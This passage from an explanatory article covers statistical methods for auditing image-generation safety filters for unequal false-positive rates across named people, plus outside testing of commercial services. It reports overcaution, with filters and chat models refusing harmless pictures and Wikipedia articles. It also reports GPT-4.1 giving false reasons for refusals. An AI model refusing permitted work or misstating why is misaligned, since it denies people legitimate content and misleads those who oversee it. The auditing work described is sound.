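n per person = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance level of 0.05, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. For rates of 5% and 10%,

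n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432

The number rises quickly as the difference gets smaller:

| False positive rates | Harmless pictures per person | Total for 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | 12 | 1,200 |
| 5% and 20% | 73 | 7,300 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 43,200 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,210 | 221,000 |

The formula is rough for very small samples, but the first row shows why a test with 15 pictures could detect a problem as large as Trump's. A test that small would almost certainly miss a person whose rate was only twice the usual one.

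Only harmless pictures count towards these totals. If the labellers reject one picture in ten, the auditor has to make 480 to get 432. The labelling would probably cost more than the computing. If two people each spent five seconds on each of 43,200 pictures, they would need 120 hours in total.

The auditor can use fewer pictures by comparing each person with the other 99 combined. The combined block rate is almost exact, and the same formula gives about 283 pictures per person. Comparing similarity scores instead of block rates reduces the number further. If the scores for one concept follow bell curves with the same spread, block rates of 5% and 10% correspond to average scores 0.363 standard deviations apart. The auditor could detect that difference with about 119 pictures per person.

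Singh and colleagues suggest a small pilot study when the rates are unknown. They also let the auditor set a tolerance and test for differences larger than, say, two percentage points. That is sensible, because no two people will have exactly the same rate. But if the true difference is five points, testing whether it exceeds two takes about 1,200 pictures per person instead of 432.

An audit that finds no significant difference has not shown that the rates are equal. To support that claim, a developer should decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, then test whether the actual difference is smaller. Singh and colleagues note that internal audits might prefer to use this test.

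### Testing a hundred names at once

Comparing every pair among 100 people takes 4,950 tests. Even if the filter treated everyone alike, about 248 of those tests would show a significant difference at the 0.05 level. Comparing each person with the rest takes only 100 tests, but about five would still be false alarms.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, the auditor finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/100, and reports all the results up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported results should be false alarms.

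*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison, including those a researcher might leave out of a report. The correction increases the number of pictures an audit needs. For rates of 5% and 10%, passing Holm's first cut-off of 0.0005 with 80% probability takes about 1,030 pictures per person instead of 432. If Rando and colleagues had made 15 pictures of Biden, their p-value would have been 0.0022, which would not pass that cut-off in a test of 100 names.

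Picking out the largest difference after seeing the results is especially misleading. Xu looked at whether LAION-Aesthetics reacted differently to changes in skin tone in seven population groups. The most different pair had a p-value of 0.014. A test of whether the seven groups varied more than chance would predict gave 0.422. (A table in the paper gives 0.155 for what seems to be the same test, but neither figure is significant.)

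*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers methods for checking many groups at once with a single set of labelled cases. One example tests only for disparities greater than 0.05, which helps avoid reporting trivial differences.

Another approach is partial pooling, which moves each person's estimated rate towards the average. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that this can remove the need for the usual corrections. Those corrections widen the interval around each estimate but leave its centre where it was. Partial pooling changes the estimate itself, and changes it most where the evidence is weakest. In a simple version,

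pooled rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = V / (V + S)

where V is the variance of the true rates between people and S is the variance from having only a limited number of pictures of this person.

Suppose the average rate is 5% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the filter blocks 2 of 10 harmless pictures of someone, that person's raw rate is 20%, but their pooled rate is about 7%. If it blocks 86 of 432, the raw rate is still about 20%, but the pooled rate is about 18%.

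The pooled rate depends on how much the model assumes rates vary between people. With the same figures, eight blocked pictures out of 15 would give a pooled rate of only 16%, because a true rate near 50% is almost impossible under the model. If most people have similar rates and a few have very high ones, this model would hide the people the auditor is looking for. The auditor should use a model that allows for extreme rates and also report the original counts.

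*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases, obtained by sharing information between groups. An audit could estimate how often a filter blocks pictures of each public figure in the same way, by sharing information between people based on their age, sex and occupation. But those traits cannot predict an association that CLIP has learned about one particular person, so the audit would still need enough pictures of each person.

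### What outsiders can test

Anyone can run the full protocol on the Stable Diffusion filter, because its code, concepts and thresholds are public. With a commercial service, outsiders often see only whether they get a picture. Cheng and colleagues counted it as a refusal when a service returned no picture or a completely masked one.

An outside auditor can compare how often a service refuses different names, but can't measure false positives in generated pictures, because only the company can see a blocked picture and check that it was harmless. The auditor could instead upload photographs already labelled harmless and ask for a trivial edit, such as a slightly brighter background. Refusals would then be easier to interpret, although a rule about editing pictures of real people might explain some of them.

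A service may rewrite prompts, so two that differ only in a name could end up differing in other ways. Cheng and colleagues began their requests to DALL-E 3 with an instruction not to add any detail. They also found very different refusal rates in its web and developer versions, so an audit should report the version and settings it used.

Some companies offer more access. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation service from OpenAI that, in summer 2025, accepted text and pictures and returned scores as well as decisions. An outsider could submit labelled photographs of 100 public figures and compare the scores. The results would apply to that service but not necessarily to the checks inside ChatGPT.

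Dai and colleagues also show why one audit is not enough. They asked several text models to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia articles, testing the chatbots every two weeks and OpenAI's moderation service every week. They kept the same version of each article so that changes in the results would come from the models.

In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more articles related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers mention political events at the time but have no evidence that they caused the changes.

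The models' stated reasons for refusing were not reliable either. In the first run, length was the stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals, although the model repeated many longer articles. An auditor of an image service should record a message about NSFW content but not assume it gives the real reason.

An auditor can test the filter alone by running the same saved pictures through it every month and looking for changed decisions. Testing the whole service requires generating new pictures from the same prompts each time. The auditor should keep some of the pictures and prompts private, since a company could otherwise adjust its filter to pass the test.

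### What developers should publish

In CLIP's model card, OpenAI advises against even a limited use such as image search without "thorough in-domain testing of the model with a specific, fixed class taxonomy". This means developers should test CLIP on the kind of pictures it will process, with the exact list of categories they will use. When OpenAI tested CLIP with degrading labels, the differences in its results by race and gender changed with the choice of categories.

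An audit of the Stable Diffusion filter should test the 17 concepts with their actual thresholds, and repeat the test whenever a concept or threshold changes. A general test of bias in CLIP is not enough. OpenAI's tests in the CLIP model card cover race, gender and age, so they would not have revealed a problem with one politician.

Birhane and colleagues had already used the card to criticise LAION-400M, whose makers filtered and tagged their collection with CLIP. The makers said their NSFW tagging was cautious and would produce extra false positives. Birhane and colleagues searched the captions for "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, and found 11,782 pictures whose caption or web address also contained a word such as "porn", "sex" or "hot". CLIP's tag marked 164 of them as NSFW and another 2,291 as uncertain. Many of the rest may have been harmless, because "hot" can describe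 food and the tag was based only on the picture. A test on a few hundred labelled pictures would have shown whether the tagging was cautious.

Rando and colleagues recommend that developers document their filters, publish and regularly update an account of known failures, and name a contact for outsiders to report problems to. They shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team, which acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect.

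To show disparities between individual people, a developer would also need to publish how many people it tested, how it chose them, how many harmless pictures of each it used, and how many of those the filter blocked. It should also give the filter's date and version, the prompts, and the rate of missed violations.

Whether to name those people is a harder question. Prabhakaran and colleagues hid the names in their chart because they considered the results sensitive. That seems right for private individuals, or for actresses whose pictures a filter associates with pornography. The public has a stronger interest in knowing about politicians, especially before an election. A developer could publish the rates for politicians by name and let independent researchers examine the rest.

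*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes a recent precedent for regular outside checks. In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had failed to get valid consent for using personal information to generate sexual deepfakes. Both companies promised quarterly reports and annual independent audits, and the commissioner reserved judgment on whether these would work. Because the case was about harmful pictures, the companies may well leave the harmless pictures their filters block out of these reports and audits.
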